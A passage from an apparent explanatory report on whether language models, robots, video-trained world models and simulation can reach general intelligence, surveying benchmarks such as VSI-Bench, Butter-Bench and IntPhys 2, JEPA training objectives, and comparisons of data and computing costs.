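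VSI-Bench, a test from December 2024, measures some of these judgements. A model is shown a video of a real room and answers questions such as how far apart two objects are, or which way to turn to reach the door. People scored 79% and the best model of the time about 45%. People were almost perfect on questions about how things were arranged, but their lead was much smaller on estimates of distance and size in metres. In August 2025, *Has GPT-5 Achieved Spatial Intelligence?* found that GPT-5 was stronger than any earlier model on a range of such tests but still fell short of people. Several generations of models have followed, so neither result measures the systems of December 2026. The results do show that models already good at written physics were much worse at judging rooms.

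A single score can also hide how stable an ability is. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) separates plain failures from performance that looks adequate but changes when the question is slightly altered. It classes predicting physical events as "embodied" reasoning, which depends on spatial intelligence and feedback from the surroundings. In the mug example, a fair test would move the camera, change the tablecloth's pattern, and check that the model's answer changes only when the mug has moved.

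### Putting a language model in charge of a robot

Controlling a robot gives a language model feedback that a photograph cannot. In October 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in practical jobs, published Butter-Bench, in which a language model steers a robot vacuum cleaner around an office. The full job is to deliver butter to someone who has asked for it. The model has to find the packages, work out which one contains the butter, notice if the person has moved, and wait until they have picked up the butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks on average, compared with 95% for people. Models had the most trouble planning routes in several stages and understanding what the person needed. Models with extra training in embodied reasoning did no better.

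The vacuum cleaner could already drive, so the low scores reflect decisions about where to go and what to do next, not clumsy motor control. A language model might be expected to handle those decisions better than any other part of robotics.

Anthropic's Project Fetch, from November 2025, is often mentioned alongside Butter-Bench, but it measured how much Claude helps people operate a robot. Two teams of Anthropic employees with no background in robotics tried to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of eight tasks, compared with six for the other, and took about half as long on the tasks that both completed. Claude mainly helped people connect to the robot and write programs for it. The experiment is good evidence that a language model's knowledge of software is useful in robotics, but it provides little evidence of whether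 Claude could judge for itself where the ball would roll.

*Embodied GPT-5.1* (Spinelli and Martins, 2026) gave a model more direct control. The researchers connected OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to a small two-wheeled robot with a camera and asked it to find a toy penguin. At each step, the model received a new picture, along with all its earlier pictures and reasoning, and chose either to drive forward or backward for a given number of seconds or to turn by a given angle. The robot carried out the command, stopped, and took the next picture.

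GPT-5.1 got the robot to touch the penguin in four of five trials. In the fifth, the robot got stuck against a table leg that it had no sensor to detect. In one run, the robot drove 60 centimetres and the penguin, which had been slightly to the left, disappeared from view. The model correctly inferred that the penguin was now further to the left and turned the robot 25 degrees that way, which required combining two pictures with the effect of a command. Later in the same run, the model lost the penguin again and steered the robot towards a different toy penguin far away on the right. The original could not have moved there, but the researchers point out that the model may never have detected the distant toy in the earlier, blurrier picture.

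In a second task, the robot had to knock the penguin over. It succeeded in two of five trials, found the penguin without toppling it in another, and never found it in the other two. In one of the successes, the robot hit the penguin but was then too close to see whether it had fallen. The model backed the robot away, saw that the penguin was still standing, and had the robot hit it again.

Spinelli and Martins see signs of physical understanding in a model that has never had a body, and the missing penguin supports that for one simple kind of prediction. But they ran only ten trials, and four successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to more than 99%. They also did not compare the model with people using the same commands, which is the comparison that makes Butter-Bench informative. Their claim that GPT-5.1 had no experience of simulated worlds in training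 is hard to check, since OpenAI does not publish a full account of its training data.

The penguin tasks also lack most of the difficulties of the fourth test. The robot had no hand, so the model never had to choose a grip or a force, and a toy that falls over does no harm. The model also had unlimited time to think between movements. If the robot had been moving a full mug, the model could have detected a spill only from the next picture.

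## Can a system learn physics by watching video?

Video shows how things fall, roll and spill, which text can only describe. People have also filmed far more of the world than robots have. Some researchers therefore expect a network to learn most of what it needs to know about objects by predicting video. This idea grew into a fourth path to general intelligence. Its supporters disagree about whether the network should predict the pictures themselves or a more abstract description of them.

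Both groups call their networks world models. The term covers more than the action-predicting models that Silver and Sutton want agents to plan with. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people also use it for video generators, learned simulators and other things.

### Predicting a description instead of a picture

In the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) argued for predicting abstract representations of video rather than pixels. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta and has since founded a company to pursue the idea. Much of what a camera records is unpredictable. If a mug tips over, the coffee will run out, but nobody can predict where each drop will land. A network that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on the drops. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA),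 combines an encoder that turns video into lists of numbers with a predictor that estimates the numbers for a part of the video it has not seen. The encoder can leave out the drops and still represent the mug as empty.

The best-known example is Meta's V-JEPA 2. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, give its training objective as:

minimise ‖ P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y)) ‖₁

Here y is a video clip and x is the same clip with some patches hidden. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Δ tells the predictor where the hidden patches are. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted numbers and the target numbers. The target numbers come from Ē, a slowly changing copy of the encoder. The letters sg stand for "stop gradient", meaning training does not adjust Ē to reduce the error.

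The copy is there to prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every video the same numbers, such as all zeros. The predictor would then always be right, but the encoder would be useless. A pixel predictor does not have this problem, because its targets are the recorded pixels. In V-JEPA 2, the encoder cannot directly make its targets easier, because the copy produces them and moves only slightly towards the encoder at each training step, for example by a thousandth of the difference between them.

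This works in practice, but Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, point out that theorists do not fully understand why. Their own model adds a second term to the loss:

loss = prediction error + λ · (departure from a bell curve)

The training program projects the encoder's outputs onto 1,024 random directions and checks whether they form a bell curve in each. Identical outputs would form a single spike, so the program would penalize collapse heavily. *Rethinking JEPA* describes an even simpler method, which is to train the target network first and then freeze it. That network learns by reconstructing pixels, so pixel reconstruction and representation prediction are less opposed than their supporters sometimes suggest.

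### From watching to moving a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 learnt from more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about anyone's actions. Meta's team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and a record of how the gripper moved. The recordings included failures and had no rewards or task labels.

The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, plans as LeCun proposed, by searching for actions whose predicted result is close to the goal. A person supplies a picture of the goal, and the program looks for the movement a that minimises:

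‖ P(a; s, z) − z_goal ‖₁

In this formula, s is the gripper's current position, and z and z_goal are the encoder's descriptions of the current picture and the goal picture. The program samples 800 possible movements, keeps the best, samples new ones near those, and repeats this ten times. The robot makes the best movement found, takes a new picture, and plans again. Planning each movement takes about 16 seconds.

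The team tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a robot model trained by imitation:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

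These are good results for so little robot data, and the model had no training data from the laboratory where it was tested. But for picking and placing, people also supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, and they tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. The percentages are also rough. The robot placed the cup more often than it grasped it in the separate grasping test, probably by chance, since there were only 20 trials.

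Assran and colleagues ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator. Planning each movement took four minutes, even with a tenth as many candidates, and the robot never completed a pick-and-place task. A larger search might have done better, but a single attempt already took more than an hour. This is a practical argument for abstraction, because planning requires predicting hundreds of possible futures, but none of them in detail.

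Later work has improved on these results. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) report a gain of 20 percentage points in grasping with a real robot in *V-JEPA 2.1*. In *JEPA-VLA* (2026), adding V-JEPA 2's representations to a vision-language-action model raised its success rate by about 7% on two simulated benchmarks. On a real task, the combined model beat the original with a fifth of the demonstrations. Watching video evidently gives a robot a useful start, but all these systems also needed recordings of actions.

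### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists study what infants know about objects by showing them impossible events. If a ball rolls behind a screen and has vanished when the screen is lifted, infants tend to look longer than when the ball is still there. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test of the original V-JEPA. The researchers showed the network pairs of videos, only one of which contained a physically impossible event, and used its prediction error as a measure of surprise. The network was right if the impossible video produced the larger error, so guessing would score 50%.

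V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, and 66% and 62% on two others. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks. A version of V-JEPA that learnt from only 128 hours of different videos still scored above 70% on every property tested. Garrido's team concluded that a machine can acquire such expectations without built-in knowledge of objects, contrary to a theory about how infants acquire them.

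V-JEPA did well on tests of whether objects keep existing and keep their shape, but scored close to chance on collisions and on whether solid objects can pass through each other. The team chose the video length that gave each model its best score on each property, so the figures are upper estimates.

Models scored lower on a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which uses realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Each scene comes in four versions, so that the same event is possible in one setting and impossible in another. For example, a ball can roll straight ahead on a clear path, but not if a brick is in the way.

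| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98% | 54% | 55% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87% | 58% | 56% |
| Cosmos | 85% | 49% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| People | not compared | 96% | 92% |

V-JEPA 2 was the best model on the main set, but its score was much closer to chance than to human scores. Part of the problem may be memory, because JEPA models of that time processed only a few seconds of video at once. If the frames showing a ball are no longer in that window, the model cannot detect that the ball is missing. The Cosmos row also weakens the claim that only JEPAs learn intuitive physics. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) repeats that models which generate pixels stay close to chance, but Cosmos, a generative model that works on compressed images, scored 85% on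 the older test.

Even a correct answer may have the wrong cause. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each impossible event became visible, and checked whether the extra prediction error occurred there. They tested a small V-JEPA, at an early stage of its training, on 150 pairs of videos:

| | Right at the place of the event | Wrong at the place of the event |
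|---|---|---|
| Right over the whole picture | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong over the whole picture | 24 | 60 |

In 19 of the 66 pairs that the usual method would have counted as successes, the network's prediction error was not higher at the impossible event itself, and the extra error came from elsewhere in the picture. Agreement between the two measures rose to about 89% by the end of training, but an untrained network also reached 89%, so agreement alone is weak evidence of understanding. Two much larger V-JEPA models had a clearer local response to some events, but all four models scored below 50% on tests of whether a moving object keeps its direction, whichever measure Xu and Cai used.

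### What video generators learn

A video generator has to show every drop in a splash of coffee. Most generators turn random noise into a plausible video step by step, much as flow matching produces robot movements, so they can show one possible splash instead of a blur of all of them. But they may still get the underlying motion wrong.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, using simple shapes that moved and collided according to known laws. The video generators predicted almost perfectly when speeds and sizes stayed within the range of the training videos. Their predictions for new combinations of familiar elements improved with scale. They failed outside the training range, and larger models did not solve the problem.

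Kang's team found that the generators imitated the closest training example. A network trained only on slow and fast balls, for example, might speed up or slow down a medium-speed ball, whereas one that had learnt that a free ball keeps its speed would get the motion right. In matching examples, the networks gave most weight to colour, then size, speed and shape. A network trained only on red balls and blue squares would therefore treat a blue ball more like a blue square. The network in the orbit study had a similar weakness. Kang's generators learnt only from artificial videos, so the result does not show what a generator trained on millions of real videos has learnt.

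Physics-IQ, introduced in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), tests large video generators on real events. The paper presents it as a test that a model can pass only if it understands physical principles such as solid mechanics and fluid dynamics. It contains 66 experiments, each filmed twice from three angles. The generator gets the start of an experiment and a description, and continues the video for five seconds. A program then compares the result with what really happened, including where things moved, when and how much. Repeating an experiment never gives exactly the same result, so a perfect score means matching one recording as closely as the other does. The best of the first models tested scored less than a third of that, and how realistic a model's videos looked had little relation to their physical accuracy.

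The test had faults. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear descriptions for 69 of the 198 test videos. One said that a tennis ball rolls towards a rubber duck but not how fast, so nobody could have predicted the result. Fifty-nine videos, including some of those 69, contained movement unrelated to the experiment. When the team corrected these problems and re-ranked six newer models, Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, and P-Video fell from fourth to last. Small differences on the original leaderboard therefore meant little. *WorldBench* (2026), which tests one physical concept at a time, also shows errors growing as predictions get longer. For a bouncing ball, the overlap between Cosmos's prediction and the true positions was 0.37 over 33 frames, where 1 is perfect, but 0.16 over 121 frames.

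In 2025 Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that video models were becoming general visual reasoners, as language models had become general text reasoners. They gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and an instruction for 62 kinds of task, most of which had nothing to do with making films. Veo 3 could outline objects, show how a tool works and trace a route through a maze. It solved 78% of small mazes within ten attempts, up from 14% for its predecessor. If all the mazes were equally hard, that would mean about one success in seven attempts, so somebody still has to pick out the right video.

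The claim is harder to judge for physics. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Veo 3's videos of a basketball bouncing downstairs respect gravity and momentum. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall because the network has learnt how apples behave, or just because the instruction said so. Veo 3 also uses a language model to rewrite instructions, and that model could be doing some of the reasoning. Wiedemer's team found that Google's language model on its own could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture, so the video network contributed something there. A fair test for the apple would describe only the set-up, as Rädsch and colleagues require, and leave the network to work out what happens.

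### Worlds that respond to actions

An ordinary generated video cannot show what would have happened if the viewer had moved a mug. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind presented in August 2025, generates each frame in response to the user's controls. A user can describe a kitchen and then walk around it for a few minutes at 24 frames a second. The network generates each new frame from earlier ones, without a separate program to store the kitchen's layout or calculate its physics. It can retain details for about a minute after they go out of view.

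Genie's first version, in 2024, also showed one way to learn about actions from video without action labels. It compared successive frames of platform games and sorted the changes into eight types, which corresponded to actions such as moving left or jumping. In January 2026 Google opened a version of Genie 3 to subscribers in the United States, with sessions of up to a minute. In February Waymo presented a driving simulator based on Genie 3 that can generate events its cars seldom or never encounter, such as a tornado.

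Genie 3 mainly lets a user move and look around, with few ways to handle objects, so it provides little evidence about whether a network can predict what happens when someone pushes a mug. A world that looks consistent may still get the physics wrong, for example by letting coffee pass through the mug.

Dreamer 4 tested a learned world model more strictly. In September 2025 Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap, of Google DeepMind, trained it on about 2,500 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make tools. The world model learnt to predict the screen from the player's mouse and keyboard actions. An agent first learnt to imitate the players and then practised by reinforcement learning inside the model. It did not play the actual game until this training was finished.

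The agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long games and found a diamond in 0.7%. Finding a diamond takes more than 20,000 actions in the right order, and no earlier agent had found one without practising in the game. These results are good evidence that the learned model captured what actions do, because an agent that had adapted to a wrong model would have failed in the real game. The model needed recorded actions for only about 100 of the 2,500 hours to respond well to most controls, and it could learn from the rest how the game looks and changes. But Dreamer 4 learnt the physics of Minecraft, a simple world made of blocks where a tree stays in the air after a player removes part of its trunk.

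### Why a general agent must contain a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have a model of the world. Brooks had held that a robot could do without one.

They consider goals made up of as many as n steps, and an agent whose chance of achieving any of them is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let p be the true probability that a certain action in a certain situation leads to a certain result. The theorem states that someone who knows only how the agent acts for each goal can calculate an estimate p̂ with an error of at most:

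|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose the agent will push a mug 100 times, and its first action commits it to one of two goals: tipping the mug over at most k times, or tipping it over more than k times. If each push has a 50% chance of tipping the mug, a competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 30 and "at most k" when k is 70. The value of k at which it switches reveals the probability that its behaviour depends on. No agent could make all such choices well without any information about mugs.

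For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and about 0.03 for goals of 501 steps, so longer goals require a more accurate model. For a rare event with p = 0.01, however, the limit for 51 steps is about 0.02, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. The theorem does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can perform perfectly without its behaviour revealing anything about these probabilities.

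The proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its world, that the world has a finite number of states, and that its rules never change. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which is not true of a kitchen where a mug can break. In an experiment with 20 states, the method still recovered a fairly accurate model when the agent failed completely at some goals, so it may work with less competent agents than the proof requires.

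The theorem supports LeCun's view that general agents need world models, but not necessarily his way of building them. A robot policy or a language model could contain a world model that nobody designed. The proof does not show whether the agent uses its model to plan, or whether it could have learnt the model from video. It also leaves some causal questions open. For example, an agent can correctly predict two simultaneous changes without knowing which caused the other.

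### Can watching separate cause from correlation?

Numbers show when a network that only watches can avoid the mistake, described earlier, of blaming spills on the people who lunge for a tipping mug. Suppose that lunging saves the mug half the time, and that 1,000 clips show mugs near the edge of a table:

| | Mug already tipping | Mug steady |
|---|---|---|
| Person lunges | 90 clips, 45 spills | 10 clips, no spills |
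| Nobody lunges | 10 clips, 10 spills | 890 clips, no spills |

Overall, 45% of the clips with a lunge end in a spill, compared with about 1% of the others, even though lunging halves the risk when a mug is tipping. A network that detects the tilt can learn this by comparing only the clips in which a mug tips, because in a few of them the person doesn't lunge. So a system can separate cause from correlation by watching if the relevant circumstances are visible and people sometimes act differently in them, and video contains many such cases.

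The method fails when an important circumstance is hidden. A closed cup looks the same full or empty, and people tend to carry full ones more carefully. A network without information about which cups are full may learn that careful walking causes spills. An agent can test this by carrying cups at random speeds, which don't depend on how full the cups are. Other senses also help. *Predicting Sight and Sound* points out that the noise of an impact carries information about an object's shape and material that silent video leaves out.

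The systems described above suggest that even a little information about actions helps a lot. After a million hours of video, V-JEPA 2 needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings that included actions. However, the people steering the robot had reasons for their movements, so the recorded actions are less informative than free experiments. Garrido and colleagues suggest that V-JEPA may have trouble with collisions because it has seen too few of them, or because a system may have to interact with objects to learn how they interact.

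*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) argues that video alone may not be enough to teach a system physics. Xu and Cai report that a V-JEPA model trained on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three small children did poorly on IntPhys 2. The amount of video was small, so the result does not settle the question. But the network also had no information about which changes in the picture the children had caused. When the picture swung to the left, the child knew whether she had turned her head or somebody had turned her. Pezzulo and colleagues describe brain circuits that make this distinction between the results of an animal's own actions and other events.

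## What does each path cost in data and computing power?

Hours of human time are a convenient unit for comparing the paths, although an hour of reading teaches different things from an hour of folding towels. The video from the three children's head cameras would play for about 20 days, while a leading language model learns from text that would take one person more than a thousand lifetimes to read.

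### One year of robot data, 86,000 years of reading

Meta trained Llama 3.1, a language model of 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word. At 250 words a minute, without ever stopping, a person would need:

15 × 10¹² × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 4.5 × 10¹⁰ minutes = 750 million hours ≈ 86,000 years

Today's biggest language models learn from tens of trillions of tokens (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 405 billion parameters needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to learn from about 15 trillion tokens.

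Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, gives a similar figure of 100,000 years for the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with the corresponding motor commands, and the largest such dataset reported by August 2025 covered about one year. Goldberg (2025) points out in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that at this rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

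Robot data is scarce because recording each hour of it has traditionally required a robot and a person to steer it. Potter adds that the person often cannot feel the object the robot is handling, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but Goldberg does not expect computers to recover precise finger movements from it in the foreseeable future.

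Goldberg proposes putting robots to work at narrow jobs, using conventional engineering where learning is not yet reliable, and saving the data they record. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. That is about seven seconds per package, so the data contain many examples of nearly the same task. Goldberg acknowledges that a general robot needs more variety, and expects companies to expand gradually from one skill to the next.

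Robots do not have to reach the 100,000-year figure. GPT-3 could already attempt many tasks after learning from about 300 billion tokens, or 1,700 years of reading by the same calculation.

### Recording people instead of robots

Since Goldberg wrote, companies have begun to record people's hands on a large scale, which doesn't require a robot. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes the wearable pincers that the robotics company Generalist uses for this. O'Shei (2026) explains in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that NVIDIA records first-person video and tracks the head and hands. Paxton (2026) introduces a similar video collection from the company Lightwheel in *Ep#102* of the podcast RoboPapers, and IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* gives a figure for the data company Scale AI.

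| Collection | Hours | Years, played without a break |
|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset in Goldberg's comparison | about 9,000 | 1 |
| Scale AI, robotics data from one year | over 100,000 | 11 |
| Lightwheel, first-person video | 100,000 | 11 |
| Generalist, for its GEN-0 model | 270,000 | 31 |
| Generalist, for its GEN-1 model | over 500,000 | 57 |
| NVIDIA, of which it has released a tenth | 1 million | 114 |

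Figure's Index is growing much faster than this. Figure's *Introducing Index* reported 30 minutes of new video every second, and *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) put the rate at about 35 minutes by September 2026. At that rate, Index gains 50,400 hours, or 5.7 years, of video every day. Its 115,000 weekly users would each have to record about three hours a week on average, which is plausible.

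At this rate Figure would match GPT-3's 1,700 years in about 300 days and Goldberg's 100,000 years in about 48 years. If it achieves the hundredfold increase it plans, 100,000 years of video would take about six months. Other companies are working at this scale. One American customer of the video-analysis company TwelveLabs wants at least 7.3 million hours of video analysed a year, according to 조 (2026) in *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화* (on competition to process first-person video for robot training).

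These rates are for raw video, and the usable amount is smaller. Figure filters its uploads for quality, checks for fraud and discards clips too similar to ones it already has. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* cites an unnamed industry expert's estimate that an hour of video costs about 100 yuan to record and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare. At those prices, and about seven yuan to the dollar, 100,000 years of video would cost $75 billion to $100 billion. One expert's estimate is weak evidence, and a large buyer would probably pay less.

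Human video has a more serious limitation: it contains no motor commands. O'Shei notes that it shows what a person was trying to do but not the forces in the joints or the limits of a particular gripper. Tracking the hands makes it easier to convert a person's movement into a robot's, but it doesn't provide the forces.

Human video may also be of little use without robot data. Physical Intelligence found that its model represented human and robot recordings quite separately at first, and that these representations overlapped more as the model trained on more varied robot data. Greater overlap went with better performance on tests of generalisation. An hour of human video is therefore more useful to a company that already has plenty of robot data, so it would be wrong simply to add human hours to robot hours and subtract the total from 100,000 years.

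### Simulated practice is cheap, but varied worlds are not

In a simulator, the amount of practice depends mainly on computing power. Figure trained the balance network of Helix 02 in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. Even at real-time speed, these would together produce about 23 years of experience an hour, or about 100,000 years in six months. By 2019, OpenAI's robot hand already had 13,000 years of simulated practice.

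However, nearly all of those 13,000 years went into one hand turning one kind of object. Recordings of people are more varied. According to Figure, 1,000 hours of Index contain 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places. The 200,000 simulated environments would produce 1,000 hours of practice in 18 seconds, but somebody would have to build the objects and places first.

Suppose one person can build a realistic room in a day and an object in an hour, including measuring the object's weight and friction. The 116 rooms and 1,146 objects would then take about 260 working days, or roughly a year, for those 18 seconds of computing. Programs can generate worlds, as DeepMind's XLand did, but only by recombining parts that people have made. The parts also have to be accurate. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

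### A child's eyes and a language model's text

Yann LeCun often argues in talks that text is a small source of data by comparison with sight. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, and LeCun assumes that each carries about one byte a second:

Child: 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 1 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Language model: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

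By this count, a child sees about as much data in four years as a language model gets from its training text, which is more than anyone could ever read. LeCun concludes that text alone will not lead to human-level intelligence. The numbers are rough. In a 2024 version, he assumed ten bytes a second for each optic nerve fibre and a smaller language model, and estimated that the child had seen 50 times as much data as the model.

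The usual objection is that raw bytes don't measure information. A child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives about 7 billion bytes by this count, but she could have predicted almost all of them from the first second. Text is repetitive too. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* describes a web crawl that shrank from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes after researchers removed repeated passages, cookie notices and the like. The remaining text is still much harder to predict than the view of a blank wall.

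LeCun replies that repetition is useful because a network that learns by prediction needs something predictable to discover. This is partly true, since a child learns that objects persist by seeing that a wall stays put. But if predictable bytes can be valuable and unpredictable ones, like the positions of coffee drops, can be worthless, then the number of bytes does not measure how much there is to learn.

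Two other facts suggest that the child's advantage doesn't come from the amount of visual data. Children born blind receive almost none and still acquire language and general intelligence. And V-JEPA 2 learnt from over 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, yet did far worse than people at detecting impossible events. The child may learn more from each hour because she can move, touch things and see what happens, or because her brain learns in a better way. LeCun's comparison can't show which explanation is right.

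### How much feedback does each example give?

A better measure of an example's value is how much information it contains that the network could not already predict. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) calculates this for language models. Picking one token out of a typical vocabulary takes about 16 bits. That falls to about 11 bits once a model has learnt how common each token is, and to about 3 once it has also learnt to use the preceding text. Each token therefore provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining.

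In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, a model may write 10,000 tokens before it learns whether its answer was right. If it had a probability p of succeeding, the result provides on average:

H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

This is at most 1 bit, when p is 0.5, and falls to 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. One bit per 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. If the task takes a million tokens, it is three million times less.

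Robots also get little feedback from each attempt, and they collect it slowly. A robot that repeats a two-minute chore for 24 hours makes 720 attempts and gets at most 720 bits of pass-or-fail feedback. By Ord's count, a language model gets that much from 240 tokens, about a long paragraph. This is one reason most robot training starts with imitation, which provides feedback on every recorded movement, and why developers add critic networks.

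Ord calls these figures ceilings because a network may not absorb all the information available to it. However, a reward that gives credit for partial success can carry more than one bit. Some bits are also more useful than others. A system learning mathematics gains far more from knowing whether a proof is valid than from knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

This helps explain why reinforcement learning has worked so well in mathematics despite the small number of bits. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning is weak in breadth rather than depth. DeepMind's early agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. The XLand agents, which practised on a vast range of games, show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce such narrow agents.

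### Effective horizon length

The delay before feedback also affects the cost of computing. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, included it in a formula in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report of 2020 (TAI stands for "transformative AI"). The effective horizon length is how much experience a system must process, on average, to tell whether a small change to its network has made it better or worse. In simplified form:

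training computation = F × H × N

Training takes F × H × N operations. F is the number of operations the network performs per second of experience, and N is the number of samples it needs, which grows with the size of the network. H is the effective horizon length, which is how many seconds of experience each sample needs before it gives useful feedback. Suppose that F is 10¹² and N is 10¹⁰. If feedback comes after one second, training takes 10²² operations. If the system has to finish a two-minute chore first, training takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and a 24-hour project raises that to 8.6 × 10²⁶. Cotra considered horizons from one second to about 30 years, so the choice of horizon could change the estimated number of operations by a factor of a billion.

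The word "effective" is important because feedback can come well before a task ends. A critic network can notice a bad grip within a second. Skills can also transfer from shorter tasks. Language models can finish day-long software tasks after learning much of what they needed from text that corrected them at every token. In software, then, the effective horizon seems to be much shorter than the work itself. (METR's "time horizon" is a different quantity.)

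Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman tested the multiplier on a toy problem in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023). Lengthening the horizon mostly multiplied the computation required, and performance improved with scale at about the same rate, as Cotra's formula implies.

### Measured returns to scale

The evidence on scaling is strongest for language. Several groups have fitted formulas for the training loss, and OpenAI's original trends spanned more than seven powers of ten. The main constraint is the supply of text. Potter cites Epoch AI's estimates that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist, and that training sets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that pace, developers who now use 30 trillion tokens would need the whole stock in about 20 months, unless they reused text or generated more.

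Most of the published evidence for robots comes from companies with products to sell. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that the error in predicting a robot's next action falls predictably as pretraining data increase, even after further training on a particular task. The company uses this curve to estimate how much more data a customer's task will need. Its *GEN-1* adds that performance improved with scale on every zero-shot task the company tracked. But the company's claim that robotics is "no longer limited by data" is premature, because the 270,000 hours of data behind it amount to only 31 years.

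Figure's curve for Helix 2.5 covers only three doublings of data. Very different curves can look alike over such a short range, so this one is a weak basis for predicting the effect of the hundredfold increase that Figure plans. 腾讯科技 reports that the company has nevertheless committed $3.5 billion of computing power to training Helix. Generalist's curve, like Figure's, forecasts prediction error rather than whether a robot will finish its chores.

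Hilton and colleagues found power laws for reinforcement learning agents trained from scratch on several simple video games and a one-against-one version of Dota 2. These laws describe how agents improve at the game they are trained on, not the growth in general ability that supporters of the simulation path hope for.

There is less agreement about reinforcement learning in language models. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares more reinforcement learning with letting a model write more reasoning before it answers. On OpenAI's published chart for its o1 model, 100 times more reasoning raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is roughly half the first, so matching the first would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. In the online version,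 *How well does RL scale?*, Ord estimates that an improvement as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times more reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis and that the slopes are based on very few points. It also cites a newer training method with more than twice the slope of an older one. If a similar gain applied to o1, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold, though the newer method's results come from much smaller training runs. The shortage of bits also doesn't explain a shallow slope by itself. If every bit requires 10,000 times more computation throughout training, the whole curve moves to the right but keeps its shape. The slope would be shallower only if feedback became scarcer during training, which may happen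 as developers move to longer tasks.

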